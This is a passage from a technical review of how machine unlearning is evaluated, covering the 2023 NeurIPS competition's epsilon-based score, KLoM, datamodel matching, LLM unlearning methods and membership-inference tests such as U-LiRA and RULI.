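This happened in Cadet and colleagues' experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits. They removed a random tenth of the training data, about 5,000 digits. Retrained models still classified 99% of those digits correctly, compared with nearly 100% for the original models. The original models and six of the unlearning methods had a Retention Deviation of 0.01, while gradient ascent had 0.04, which is worse than no unlearning. A simple membership test on the original models was right only 51% of the time. On CIFAR-100, where the original models had memorised far more, their Retention Deviation was 0.85.

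Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, make this objection in general. They argue that with a random forget set, the unlearned model is nearly always similar to the original, so a good score cannot be used to distinguish real unlearning from a copy of the old weights. When they instead chose training examples with a large influence on the model, the unlearned models differed significantly from the retrained ones. Larger forget sets also led to such differences. They warn that the choice of data set can mislead too.

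Influential examples are a hard test, and a method that fails on them may still handle ordinary requests well. Cadet and colleagues argue that random forget sets fairly represent deletion requests from users of an image classifier. That is plausible if each user contributed one photograph. But when someone asks a company to delete all the data it holds on them, the deleted examples resemble one another, so a retrained model has fewer similar examples to generalise from.

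Georgiev and colleagues therefore tested both random CIFAR-10 forget sets and groups of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that existing methods behaved in ways that random forget sets had not revealed. Georgiev and colleagues also reported the score of a method that does nothing, and earlier unlearning methods often did worse overall. A paper should at least report the original model's score, since a method has to beat it to support any claim of forgetting.

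### Estimating ε by experiment

Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$ by training many models. Suppose a tester receives one model and must say whether it came from unlearning or retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues define the false positive rate (FPR) as the share of unlearned models that the tester calls retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) as the share of retrained models that the tester calls unlearned.

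Let $R$ be the set of models that the tester calls retrained. A retrained model falls in $R$ with probability $1 - \text{FNR}$, and an unlearned model does so with probability FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives

$$1 - \text{FNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

The same reasoning for the models outside $R$ gives

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} + \delta.$$

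Solving both for $\varepsilon$ and keeping the larger answer produces the estimate:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

Suppose FPR is 0.1, FNR is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0. The first expression is $\log(0.9/0.2) = \log 4.5$, about 1.50, and the second is $\log(0.8/0.1) = \log 8$, about 2.08. The estimate is the larger value, 2.08. The tester labels 80% of retrained models and 10% of unlearned ones as "retrained", and this ratio of eight is impossible for a method with $\varepsilon$ below 2.08.

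Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound. A tester who guesses by tossing a coin has error rates of 0.5 and gets an estimate of zero for any method, however bad. So a low estimate may only mean that the tester was weak, although a high one is evidence that unlearning failed. Researchers therefore try many tests and keep the one that gives the highest estimate.

The number of models also limits the estimate. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the highest finite estimate is about 6.2. Triantafillou and colleagues treat perfect separation as an infinite $\varepsilon$. If only one of the two error rates is zero, they discard the test, on the assumption that more models would have produced an error. Discarding these tests is reasonable for small samples, but it could hide a real failure if unlearning never produces some outputs that retraining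 does.

### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

The competition applied this estimate to a network that sorts photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and no person had photographs in both the forget set and the retain set. The competition ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and attracted 1,121 teams.

Each team submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models. The organisers ran the code 512 times from a single original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. They limited all 512 runs to eight hours in total, or about 56 seconds each, which was about 20% of retraining time. They kept the details of their tests secret so that teams would not design methods around them, and used a fresh split of the data for the final ranking.

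Comparing millions of weights directly would be impractical, so the tests used one number for each deleted photograph, the model's confidence $p$ in the correct age group. They converted it to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out confidences near 1, so 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Some tests used a single cut-off and classified everything on one side as unlearned. Others used two cut-offs and assigned values between them to the more tightly bunched group, because unlearned outputs sometimes clustered in the middle of the retrained range.

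Every deleted photograph $s$ got its own estimate $\varepsilon^s$, and the organisers turned these into points:

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathcal{H}(\varepsilon^s), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{2^{\,n(\varepsilon)}}.$$

Here $n(\varepsilon)$ is the number of the bin that contains $\varepsilon$, where bins are 0.5 wide and numbered from one. An estimate below 0.5 scores one point, and each later bin scores half as much as the one before it. The estimate of 2.08 from the example above falls in the fifth bin and scores 1/16.

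The final score also takes account of accuracy on the retain set and the test set:

$$\text{Score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(\text{unlearned})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(\text{retrained})} \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}(\text{unlearned})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}(\text{retrained})}.$$

This formula penalises lost accuracy only lightly. Losing a tenth of the test accuracy lowers the score by a tenth, whereas moving every photograph up one bin halves it. The entry with the highest $\mathcal{F}$ reset 99% of the network's weights before training on the retain set again, and its score fell more than any other entry's when the organisers adjusted for accuracy.

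Averaging the points also makes the standard less strict than the formal definition. If 90 out of 100 photographs have an estimate below 0.5 and the other ten have estimates above 6, then $\mathcal{F}$ is still about 0.9, although a tester could easily tell the unlearned model from a retrained one on those ten. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the worst photograph instead, but many methods were about equally bad on their worst case, so this hardly separated the methods. That is a good reason to rank by the average, even though it can hide poor unlearning of some people's photographs.

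### What the competition found

In most entries, an erasing step reset some of the weights, added noise or pushed the model's predictions on deleted faces away from the original ones. A repair step then trained the model on the retain set. The winning entry first made the model unsure about the deleted faces. It then alternated between ordinary training and pushing the model's outputs for those faces away from its outputs for retained faces.

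Several top entries beat NegGrad+, SCRUB, SalUn, random labelling and the sparsity penalty. Triantafillou and colleagues tuned these older methods on the competition's score to make the comparison fairer. It still somewhat favours the entries, because the teams spent weeks improving their methods against that score.

The accuracy gap was a poor substitute for $\mathcal{F}$. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, with 93.6% accuracy on the forget set compared with 85.6% for retrained models. But several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different values of $\mathcal{F}$, as one would expect if errors on individual photographs cancel out.

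Starting all 512 runs from one original model saved much computation but affected the results. A method that adds no noise cannot easily reproduce the variety among retrained models when every run starts from the same model. The winning entry was the least random of those that Triantafillou and colleagues analysed, and its $\mathcal{F}$ rose when they repeated the evaluation with many original models. The other variations they tried left the ranking of the methods largely unchanged. In one, they chose the cut-offs on one set of models and measured the error rates on another, which raised the scores slightly.

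The results carried over only partly to a second data set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Some of the top entries still beat the older methods with little or no retuning, but a small search found no settings that worked well for the winning entry. The fifth-placed entry transposes the filters in the network's convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues left it out because they could not reproduce it, but Cadet and colleagues later found it among the most reliable of the 18 methods they compared.

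### KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues proposed a simpler comparison called KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. The margin measures how strongly a model prefers the correct class to the others. For an input $x$, let $f_x$ be a model's margin on it. KLoM is the KL divergence between the margins of retrained and unlearned models:

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_x(A(D \setminus S)) \,\|\, f_x(U(A(D), S, D))\big).$$

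Georgiev and colleagues retrain 100 models, produce 100 unlearned ones and sort the margins of each group into 20 bins. They assign empty bins a probability of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the score at about 12.

Suppose the retrained models' margins are split evenly between two bins. If the unlearned models' margins are split 80% to 20% between the same bins, KLoM is 0.22. If they all fall in one of the bins, KLoM is 5.1, because unlearning never produces an outcome that retraining produces half the time. In the reverse case, where the retrained models' margins all fall in one bin and the unlearned models' margins are split evenly, KLoM is only 0.69.

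KLoM's main advantage is that it can detect a ruined model that passes a membership test. Tests such as U-LiRA compare an unlearned model's outputs on deleted examples with its outputs on examples it never saw. A broken model with a margin of 7 on every input gives identical outputs on both kinds of example, so the test is right half the time, which is the score for perfect unlearning. Retrained models have different margins on different inputs, so KLoM is high on inputs where those margins are not near 7.

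Real methods can also score well because of this weakness. Georgiev and colleagues ran gradient ascent with too large a step size and got a nearly perfect result on U-LiRA, even though accuracy on validation images fell by about 20%.

KLoM can miss this kind of damage if it is measured only on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues report that, for one group of 500 related images, the gradient ascent settings with the lowest KLoM on the forget set left a model with 10.9% accuracy, close to random guessing among ten classes, while retrained models had 88.5%. They therefore also measure KLoM on retained and validation images, and report the 95th percentile along with the average because an average can hide a few bad failures.

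KLoM and the competition's score both compare models one example at a time, so they can miss differences in how results on different examples are related. Suppose every retrained model classifies exactly one of two deleted photographs correctly, with each photograph equally likely to be the one, while the unlearning procedure produces models that classify both correctly half the time and neither correctly the other half. Each photograph has a 50% chance of a correct label under both procedures, so a score based on single photographs could be perfect. But checking both photographs on a single model would show which procedure produced it.

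### What the comparisons cost

The table gives the number of models each evaluation trains from scratch. It excludes unlearning runs, which take less compute. The last three rows are versions that Triantafillou and colleagues tried after the competition. Each version produces 20 estimates of $\mathcal{F}$ to show how uncertain the estimate is.

| Evaluation | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
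| One accuracy gap | 1 | 1 |
| Cadet and colleagues, for each data set and architecture | 10 | 10 |
| KLoM | 100 | 100 |
| NeurIPS competition | 1 | 512 |
| Same models for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Repeated draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |

If unlearning takes a fifth of the time of retraining, each deletion saves four fifths of a training run. An operator would need 640 deletions to make up for training the competition's 512 retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. An operator could evaluate a method once and use it many times, but that works only if its performance carries over to new forget sets, and the results on handwritten characters give some reason to doubt that it does.

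### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly use only a few retrained models. In the 2025 version of their benchmark, Cadet and colleagues average over ten seeds and report Retention Deviation alongside the result of a simple membership test. They also count how often each method achieves one of the best trade-offs between the two, meaning no other method is at least as good on both and better on one.

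The rankings depend on how the results are combined. Across nine pairings of data set and architecture, Masked Small Gradients came joint first on both measures because it was nearly always in the leading group. But it never offered one of the best trade-offs, because in each pairing another method matched or beat it on both measures. A noise-based method that ranked lower on each measure offered one of the best trade-offs four times.

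Some other benchmarks measure how similar the unlearned model's internal representations are to the retrained model's. TOFU's forget quality applies a statistical test to the answers of the retrained and unlearned language models.

Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, measures how much of retraining's benefit unlearning recovers. His models judge from video how engaged a person is, and he removes all clips of three people whose labels look unreliable. Retraining without those people improves the model. Unlearning achieves 89.3% of that improvement on one data set and 92.5% on another, with about a quarter of the computation that retraining needs.

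This measure suits the removal of bad data, where the owner mainly wants a better model. It is little use for judging privacy, because a model can improve on new videos and still reveal whose clips it saw in training. It can also be unstable when the improvement is small. Suppose the original model has 60% accuracy, the retrained model 64% and the unlearned model 63.6%, so the unlearned model has recovered 90% of the gain. If the retrained model had reached 63% with another random seed, the figure would be 120%, and if it had reached 65%, the figure would be 72%.

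## Training a model towards predicted retrained outputs

Georgiev and colleagues get around the missing-targets problem by training the original model towards estimates of a retrained model's outputs, a method they call datamodel matching. They first tested whether a model can learn to copy a retrained model's real outputs, then replaced those outputs with predictions.

### Copying a retrained model's outputs

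Oracle matching assumes that someone can supply the retrained model's outputs, though not its weights. Training uses the whole forget set and a random sample of the retain set. For each example $x$, it lowers the squared difference

$$\|f_x(w) - f_x^{\text{retrained}}\|^2,$$

where $f_x(w)$ is the current model's list of logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities.

In the four-weight model, where fine-tuning left the fourth output at 20, oracle matching moves that output towards its retrained value of zero. With a step size of 0.1, the output falls to 16 and then to 12.8, and the steps keep shrinking as it approaches zero. Unlike gradient ascent, oracle matching can also lower the error on a deleted example if retraining would have lowered it.

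Georgiev and colleagues tested this on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a part of ImageNet sorted into 17 broad classes. Each forget set had at most 1,000 images. The baselines were gradient ascent, fine-tuning, SCRUB, leaving the model unchanged, and retraining for all or part of the usual time. On KLoM, which compares the margins of unlearned and retrained models, oracle matching came much closer to retraining than the other unlearning methods did on forget, retain and validation images. It used less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while a shortened retraining run needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

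Training the model to match its targets on about 4% of the training data, or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, also brought its outputs on most of the other retained images close to those of a retrained model. Outputs on the worst-matched images still differed somewhat, especially in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes some of the original model's overfitting to those images.

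Stopping time also mattered much less than for SCRUB. Once the model's outputs on an image matched those of retrained models, further training rarely made them diverge.

### Predicting the outputs with datamodels

Data attribution estimates how training examples affect a model's outputs. A datamodel is an attribution tool that predicts the output on one input $x$ from the list of examples in the training set. The linear version gives each training example a fixed contribution. For any subset $T$ of the full data,

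$$\hat f_x(T) = \beta_0(x) + \sum_{i \in T}\beta_i(x) \approx f_x(A(T)).$$

To estimate the coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data and recorded each model's output on $x$. They then fitted the coefficients by minimising

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat f_x(T_j) - f_x(A(T_j))\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i(x)|,$$

where $T_j$ is the data for model $j$ and $m$ is the number of models. The penalty sets many coefficients to zero, which is reasonable because most training images hardly affect the output on any one input.

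To predict the effect of deleting the forget set $S$, they subtract its contributions from the original model's real output:

$$h(x) = f_x(w) - \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i(x).$$

Suppose the forget set contains four photographs, and the original model gives one of them, a photograph of a dog, a "dog" logit of 6.0. That photograph's own coefficient is 1.8, the coefficients for photographs of two similar dogs are 0.7 and 0.4, and the coefficient for a photograph of a ship is −0.1. These add up to 2.8, so the target logit is 6.0 − 2.8 = 3.2. For a photograph of another dog in the retain set, the target might be 0.5 below the original logit, because the deleted dog photographs had helped the model to recognise it.

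An example's coefficient for its own output is essentially its memorisation score. Using only that coefficient would give a target of 4.2 for the deleted dog. Georgiev and colleagues found this shortcut good enough for random forget sets, whose images are mostly unrelated, but it did worse on sets of related images.

Datamodel matching repeats the oracle-matching procedure with the corrected output $h(x)$ as the target. In the experiments, $h(x)$ was close to the retrained model's output for almost all images. An operator could publish $h(x)$ directly and leave the weights unchanged, but every new input would then need its own datamodel, and the operator would have to keep the original weights, which a privacy request may rule out.

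### Results and costs

Datamodel matching did nearly as well as oracle matching and beat all the earlier gradient-based methods. The earlier methods had an advantage in this comparison, because Georgiev and colleagues tuned them separately for each forget set but kept most settings fixed for datamodel matching.

Across the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, the models had a test accuracy of 89.5% to 89.9%, compared with 88.3% to 88.5% for retrained models. The extra point of accuracy is harmless in practice, but it is still a mismatch with the retrained models. SCRUB's test accuracy fell to about 82% on two of the sets.

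The compute figures leave out the datamodels, because an operator builds them once and can then handle many requests. If training on half the data takes half as long, training 20,000 models to build them takes as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. An operator who saves 95% of a run on each deletion would need about 10,500 deletions to save that much compute. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which would lower the number of deletions needed to about 530.

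They also tried TRAK, a faster attribution method based on influence functions. It used about a thousandth of the compute, which puts the break-even point at about 11 deletions. Its results were worse than the regression's but better than those of the earlier methods, so TRAK is the more practical version for most operators.

The experiments cover only one deletion request per model. After many requests, the model may have changed so much that the stored coefficients no longer fit it. The coefficients also come from models trained on the deleted data, so an operator who keeps them for later requests keeps something derived from that data.

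### Faster convergence in ridge regression

Known targets may have a second advantage, which Georgiev and colleagues study in ridge regression, meaning linear regression with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights. Their version has more weights than examples. The retrained model $w_*$ is the single minimum of the loss on the retain set. Let $w_0$ be the original weights, $X$ the inputs of all the examples and $X_R$ those of the retained ones. After $t$ full-batch steps of size $\eta$, fine-tuning leaves

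$$w_t - w_* = \big(I - 2\eta(X_R^\top X_R + \lambda I)\big)^t(w_0 - w_*),$$

and oracle matching leaves

$$w_t - w_* = \big(I - 2\eta X^\top X\big)^t(w_0 - w_*).$$

In a direction where the forget examples vary and the retained ones do not, only the penalty moves the weights during fine-tuning, so each step multiplies the gap by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. Oracle matching includes the forget examples and multiplies the gap by about $1 - 2\eta s$, where $s$ measures how strongly those examples vary in that direction. In the paper's main simulation, $\lambda$ was 4 and $s$ would have been roughly 300. With $\eta = 0.0005$, ten steps of fine-tuning would leave about 96% of the gap, and ten steps of oracle matching would leave about 3%.

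Nearly all the change that retraining required lay in such directions, so matching outputs on retained examples alone made almost no progress. With $\lambda = 400$, the penalty was strong enough to make fine-tuning slightly faster than oracle matching.

Oracle matching's advantage is clearer when each step uses only a few examples. Georgiev and colleagues prove that its expected squared distance from the target then shrinks exponentially, while fine-tuning with a constant step size can do no better than $1/t^2$. The one-weight model shows why. At the retrained output of 4, a fine-tuning step on the example with target 2 lowers the output and a step on the example with target 6 raises it, so the output keeps moving around 4. In oracle matching every example has the target 4, so no step moves a model that is already there. The proof assumes exact targets, and predicted ones would lead to a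 slightly different model.

### When the predictions are wrong

*Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) tested datamodel matching on a much larger forget set. Its classifiers sort CIFAR-10 images into vehicles and animals, and the forget set is all the airplanes, a tenth of the data. The table gives the percentage of airplanes that each model classifies as vehicles. The first two classifiers are small networks on top of DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image model.

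| Model | DINOv2, linear layer | DINOv2, one hidden layer | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Retrained | 51.6% | 59.1% | 45.6% |
| Datamodels from 1,000 random halves | 98.8% | 98.8% | 90.4% |
| Datamodels from 200 sets of whole groups | 48.6% | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| Same, with poorly trained models | 94.3% | 88.1% | 65.9% |

The standard method barely unlearned anything. Each of the 1,000 models was trained on a random half of the data, which contains about 2,500 airplanes. That is plenty for learning that airplanes are vehicles, so none of the models showed how a model behaves without any airplanes. The penalty probably made this worse by removing thousands of small contributions that together would have mattered. Dine and Furon fixed the problem by including or leaving out each kind of vehicle or animal as a whole. That works well, but the operator has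 to guess in advance which groups people will want deleted. Georgiev and colleagues' finding that datamodels carry over to new forget sets therefore holds for the small sets they tested but not for this large one.

Dine and Furon also derive how prediction errors affect the result. Let $\hat p$ and $\hat p_r$ be the predicted class probabilities with and without the forget set. Their method adds $\eta(\log \hat p_r - \log \hat p)$ to the original model's logits, where $\eta$ is now a scale for the correction. Datamodel matching uses $\eta = 1$. If $f$ is the original model's output, $q_\eta$ the corrected one and $p_r$ the ideal distribution without the forget set, then on average over inputs

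$$\text{KL}(p_r \| q_\eta) = \text{KL}(p_r \| f) + Z(\eta) + \eta\big[\text{KL}(p_r \| \hat p_r) - \text{KL}(p_r \| \hat p)\big].$$

The normalising term $Z(\eta)$ is zero or negative up to some maximum scale, which a simple search can find. Up to that scale, the correction cannot make the outputs worse on average if $\hat p_r$ is at least as close to the ideal as $\hat p$ is. The correction can still work when both predictions are quite inaccurate, because their shared errors largely cancel.

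A larger scale can also compensate for predicted changes that are too small. For the linear classifier in the last row of the table, the search chose a scale of 2.4, and the figure fell from 94.3% to 54.7%, close to the retrained model's 51.6%. Rescaling did not fix the datamodels built from random halves. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the outputs on some deleted examples may still move away from their targets.

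Dine and Furon's own prediction method needs no extra training runs. It groups the training examples by class and by whether they belong to the forget set, then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group's features. Leaving the forget groups out of the calculation gives $\hat p_r$. For the classifier with one hidden layer, the best version took 4.7% of retraining time and classified 61.9% of airplanes as vehicles, compared with 59.1% for the retrained model. Its average KL divergence from the retrained model on the forget set was 0.48, compared with 5.0 for the original model. This was still well above the 0.20 reached with whole-group datamodels and the 0.01 between two retrained models.

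### Language models

Georgiev and colleagues say that extending their method to language models would need new techniques to limit the computation. For a ten-class image classifier, the method has to predict ten outputs per image, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens at every position in a text.

Small models, at least, can be trained to copy a retrained model's outputs closely. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The difference between their outputs fell almost to zero, but the matched model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

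Small auxiliary models can predict the change with less compute. A 2025 method by Suriyakumar and colleagues trains one auxiliary model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then adds a multiple of the difference between their outputs to the large model's output. Dine and Furon show that this method has the same form as their own correction. Users of such methods have so far set the multiple by hand.

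Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, use attribution without predicting a retrained model's outputs. They train a small language model to guess which data owner's text a response most resembles. The large model then answers questions about the forget set, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that the classifier does not attribute to the owner who wants the data deleted. A separate term keeps its behaviour on the retain set close to the original's. (*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) applies attribution to individual tokens instead.)

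They tested the method, DareU, on TOFU and on abstracts of scientific papers. The table gives results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Overlap is the share of the reference text that the model reproduces in the right order.

| | Original | Retrained | DareU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, overlap on forget set | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.407 |
| TOFU, overlap on retain set | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.797 |
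| Abstracts, overlap on forget set | 0.825 | 0.172 | 0.456 |
| Abstracts, overlap on retain set | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.704 |

On TOFU this is a good match on the forget set, though performance on the retain set was somewhat worse. DareU had a better Tug-of-War score than gradient ascent, SCRUB or NPO, and took 471 seconds, compared with 1,224 for retraining. On the abstracts it retained much more of the forget set and reduced performance on other data more, but its Tug-of-War score was again the best of the methods tested.

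Lu and colleagues argue that attribution solves the missing-targets problem because the right score for every deleted example is zero. This would hold for a perfect measure of influence, but their classifier measures only resemblance. A retrained model that correctly infers an invented author's birthplace may give an answer that resembles the deleted one, and training the score towards zero would wrongly discourage that answer.

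A ruined model can also score low. Lu and colleagues argue that their objective does not favour gibberish, citing one gibberish response that scores 0.28, well above the retrained model's 0.006 on the same question. But in their results gradient ascent has an average score of 0.013, lower than DareU's 0.324, and its answers have almost no overlap with the reference text on any of the sets. DareU's answers probably stay coherent in large part because of the terms that hold it close to its earlier behaviour.

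## Tests for traces of individual deleted examples

People who ask a company to delete their data may care less about how closely the model matches a retrained one on average than about whether an outsider can still tell that their data was used for training. Membership inference can measure this if it compares deleted examples with examples that were never used for training.

Hayes and colleagues describe the comparison as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set and tosses a coin to decide whether to show an attacker a deleted example or one that was never in the training data. The attacker has the unlearned model, knows how the challenger trained and altered it, and guesses which kind of example it is. If unlearning left no trace, the attacker would be right half the time.

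### One rule for all examples or one for each

The common version of the test applies the same rule to every example. The tester collects the unlearned model's losses on half of the forget set and on an equal number of never-seen examples, then fits a classifier to separate the two groups. The tester then measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half and on more never-seen examples.

A single rule for all examples misses traces that are small compared with the differences between examples. Suppose the tester records the log-odds of the model's confidence in the correct label, as in the NeurIPS competition. Some photographs are easy and others hard, so the values for never-seen photographs range evenly from 0 to 10. If unlearning leaves every deleted photograph exactly 1 higher than it should be, the values for deleted photographs range from 1 to 11, and the best single cut-off is right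 only 55% of the time. But if the tester knew that one photograph scores about 4 in models that never saw it and about 5 in models that unlearned it, a cut-off of 4.5 would nearly always be right for that photograph, as long as its scores vary little from model to model.

U-LiRA makes a separate rule for each example in this way. It adapts LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed for ordinary membership inference. The tester trains many extra models, called shadow models, to learn how the training and unlearning procedures treat the example:

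1. Draw a training set that includes the example and train a model on it.
2. Unlearn the example and record the log-odds that the unlearned model gives its correct label.
3. Train another model on the same data without the example and record its log-odds too.
4. Repeat with new training sets, then fit one bell curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the retrained models.
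5. Query the model under test and compare how well its log-odds fit the two curves.

If the model under test gives the value $o$, the estimated probability that the example was in the training data and then deleted is

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $o$, and the subscripts $u$ and $r$ stand for the unlearned and retrained shadow models. Suppose the unlearned models average 3 and the retrained ones 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 2.5 then gives a probability of about 73%, so the tester guesses that the example was deleted.

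If the tester knew both distributions exactly, comparing likelihoods would be the best possible test. But U-LiRA only estimates them from a limited number of models and reduces each model to a single number, so stronger attacks may exist.

### How much the common test missed

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They made 40 unlearned models from each classifier, each by deleting a different random set of 200 images, all from the same class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. They used half of these as shadow models and attacked the other half. Every image in the class had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

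Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or the sparsity penalty, the two best methods, the common test's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the common test scored 55%, U-LiRA would score 60% to 65%. These methods therefore remove a good part of the trace, but much less than the common test suggests. U-LiRA did better even though it had to learn its rule from other models, while the common test learned from the model under attack.

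These classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on test images because they were trained on half the usual data and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images that reduce overfitting). Models that overfit reveal more about their training data, so the same unlearning methods may look better on classifiers that overfit less.

Both tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses this to justify tests that need less compute when checking whether a change improves an existing method. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but such a test can't show that the better method is good enough for a privacy request.

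The gap was wider for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, plus 100 random strings, 100 invented personal details and 100 false or hostile answers. They then unlearned one of the three added groups. For the personal details and the false or hostile answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never dropped below about 80%, although unlearning again appeared to have worked when measured with the common test.

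### Uneven protection

Unlearning can reduce the privacy risk for some people's data while increasing it for others'. Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's estimated probability of membership, averaged over 100 models, before and after deletion for each of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in the chosen class. Most methods lowered this probability for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some. Fine-tuning only the last layers changed it very little for most images.

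Different kinds of data also need different amounts of unlearning. With one method, U-LiRA's accuracy on the random strings dropped sharply after two epochs, because the unlearned and retrained models then had similar losses on those strings. Further unlearning pushed the losses past those of the retrained models, and the attack's accuracy rose to 100%. After ten epochs, the losses on the personal details were still moving slowly towards the retrained models' losses.

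Test results also vary by chance from one model to another. Hayes and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-10 image from 100 models that differed only in the order of their training data. U-LiRA's average estimate for the image was above 90%, but it wrongly classified the image as never seen in ten of the models. A company that runs the method once can't tell from the average which result it got.

Deletion may also weaken the privacy of people who never asked for it. After unlearning with NegGrad+, U-LiRA identified nearly 70% of the retained images as training data with higher confidence than before. SCRUB and the sparsity penalty had this effect on more than half. Hayes and colleagues think this happens because these methods train further on the retain set and overfit to it.

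Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar effect even with full retraining. A standard membership attack recognised about 80% of retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before deletion and more than 90% after the model had been retrained. With SCRUB the rate rose from about 81% to 88%, and with the sparsity penalty from 81% to 84%. The approximate methods therefore exposed retained data no more than retraining did in this experiment. Hayes and colleagues compared only with the original model, so their results do not show how much of the increase retraining would also have caused.

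Fu and colleagues' percentages are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, because an attack that called every image a training image would score 100%. Stronger attacks on retained data, including the one in *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compare a model's outputs before and after deletion, so they require access to both versions.

### Separate tests for privacy and for closeness to retraining

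An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one without revealing which examples were deleted. Suppose retrained models give a photograph log-odds of about 5, and unlearned models give it about 3, whether it was deleted or never in their training data, because the unlearning method made them less confident about everything. A tester can easily tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones, but an attacker who has only an unlearned model cannot tell from the log-odds whether the photograph was ever in the training data.

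Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore measure the two things separately. Their framework, RULI, collects outputs for an example $z$ from models that unlearned it ($Q_u$), from models that never trained on it but unlearned other data ($Q_h$), and from retrained models ($Q_R$). The privacy test and the closeness test use the ratios

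$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(o \mid Q_u)}{p(o \mid Q_h)}, \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{p(o \mid Q_u)}{p(o \mid Q_R)}.$$

Naderloui and colleagues object that U-LiRA mixes traces of the deleted example with general changes to the model, because it compares unlearned models with retrained ones. The objection applies to the algorithm as Hayes and colleagues wrote it and to their PaLM 2 experiment, where some of the 80% accuracy may reflect general changes. It does not apply to their CIFAR-10 experiment, because the outputs for never-seen images came from models that had unlearned other images.

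RULI also concentrates on vulnerable images, those easiest to recognise with an ordinary LiRA attack. Naderloui and colleagues deleted these together with well-protected images, which are hard to recognise, but ran the privacy test only on the vulnerable ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, and includes results for their own version of U-LiRA.

| Test | Sparsity penalty | SCRUB |
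|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, random images of one class | 50.2% | 53.8% |
| U-LiRA, vulnerable images | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| RULI privacy test, vulnerable images | 54.4% | 65.5% |
| RULI closeness test, mixed forget set | 81.1% | 67.4% |

For SCRUB, choosing vulnerable images raised attack accuracy by nine points, while switching from U-LiRA to RULI raised it by less than three. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice between these two attacks. With false alarms limited to 1% of never-seen images, RULI still identified 11.8% of the vulnerable images that SCRUB had deleted.

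The sparsity penalty did well on privacy but badly on closeness to retraining. A related experiment may explain why. The unlearned model correctly classified only 45% of the vulnerable images in the retain set, compared with 96% for a retrained model. The method had forgotten many images that nobody asked to have deleted, which makes the deleted ones less conspicuous, so it would score well if judged on privacy alone.

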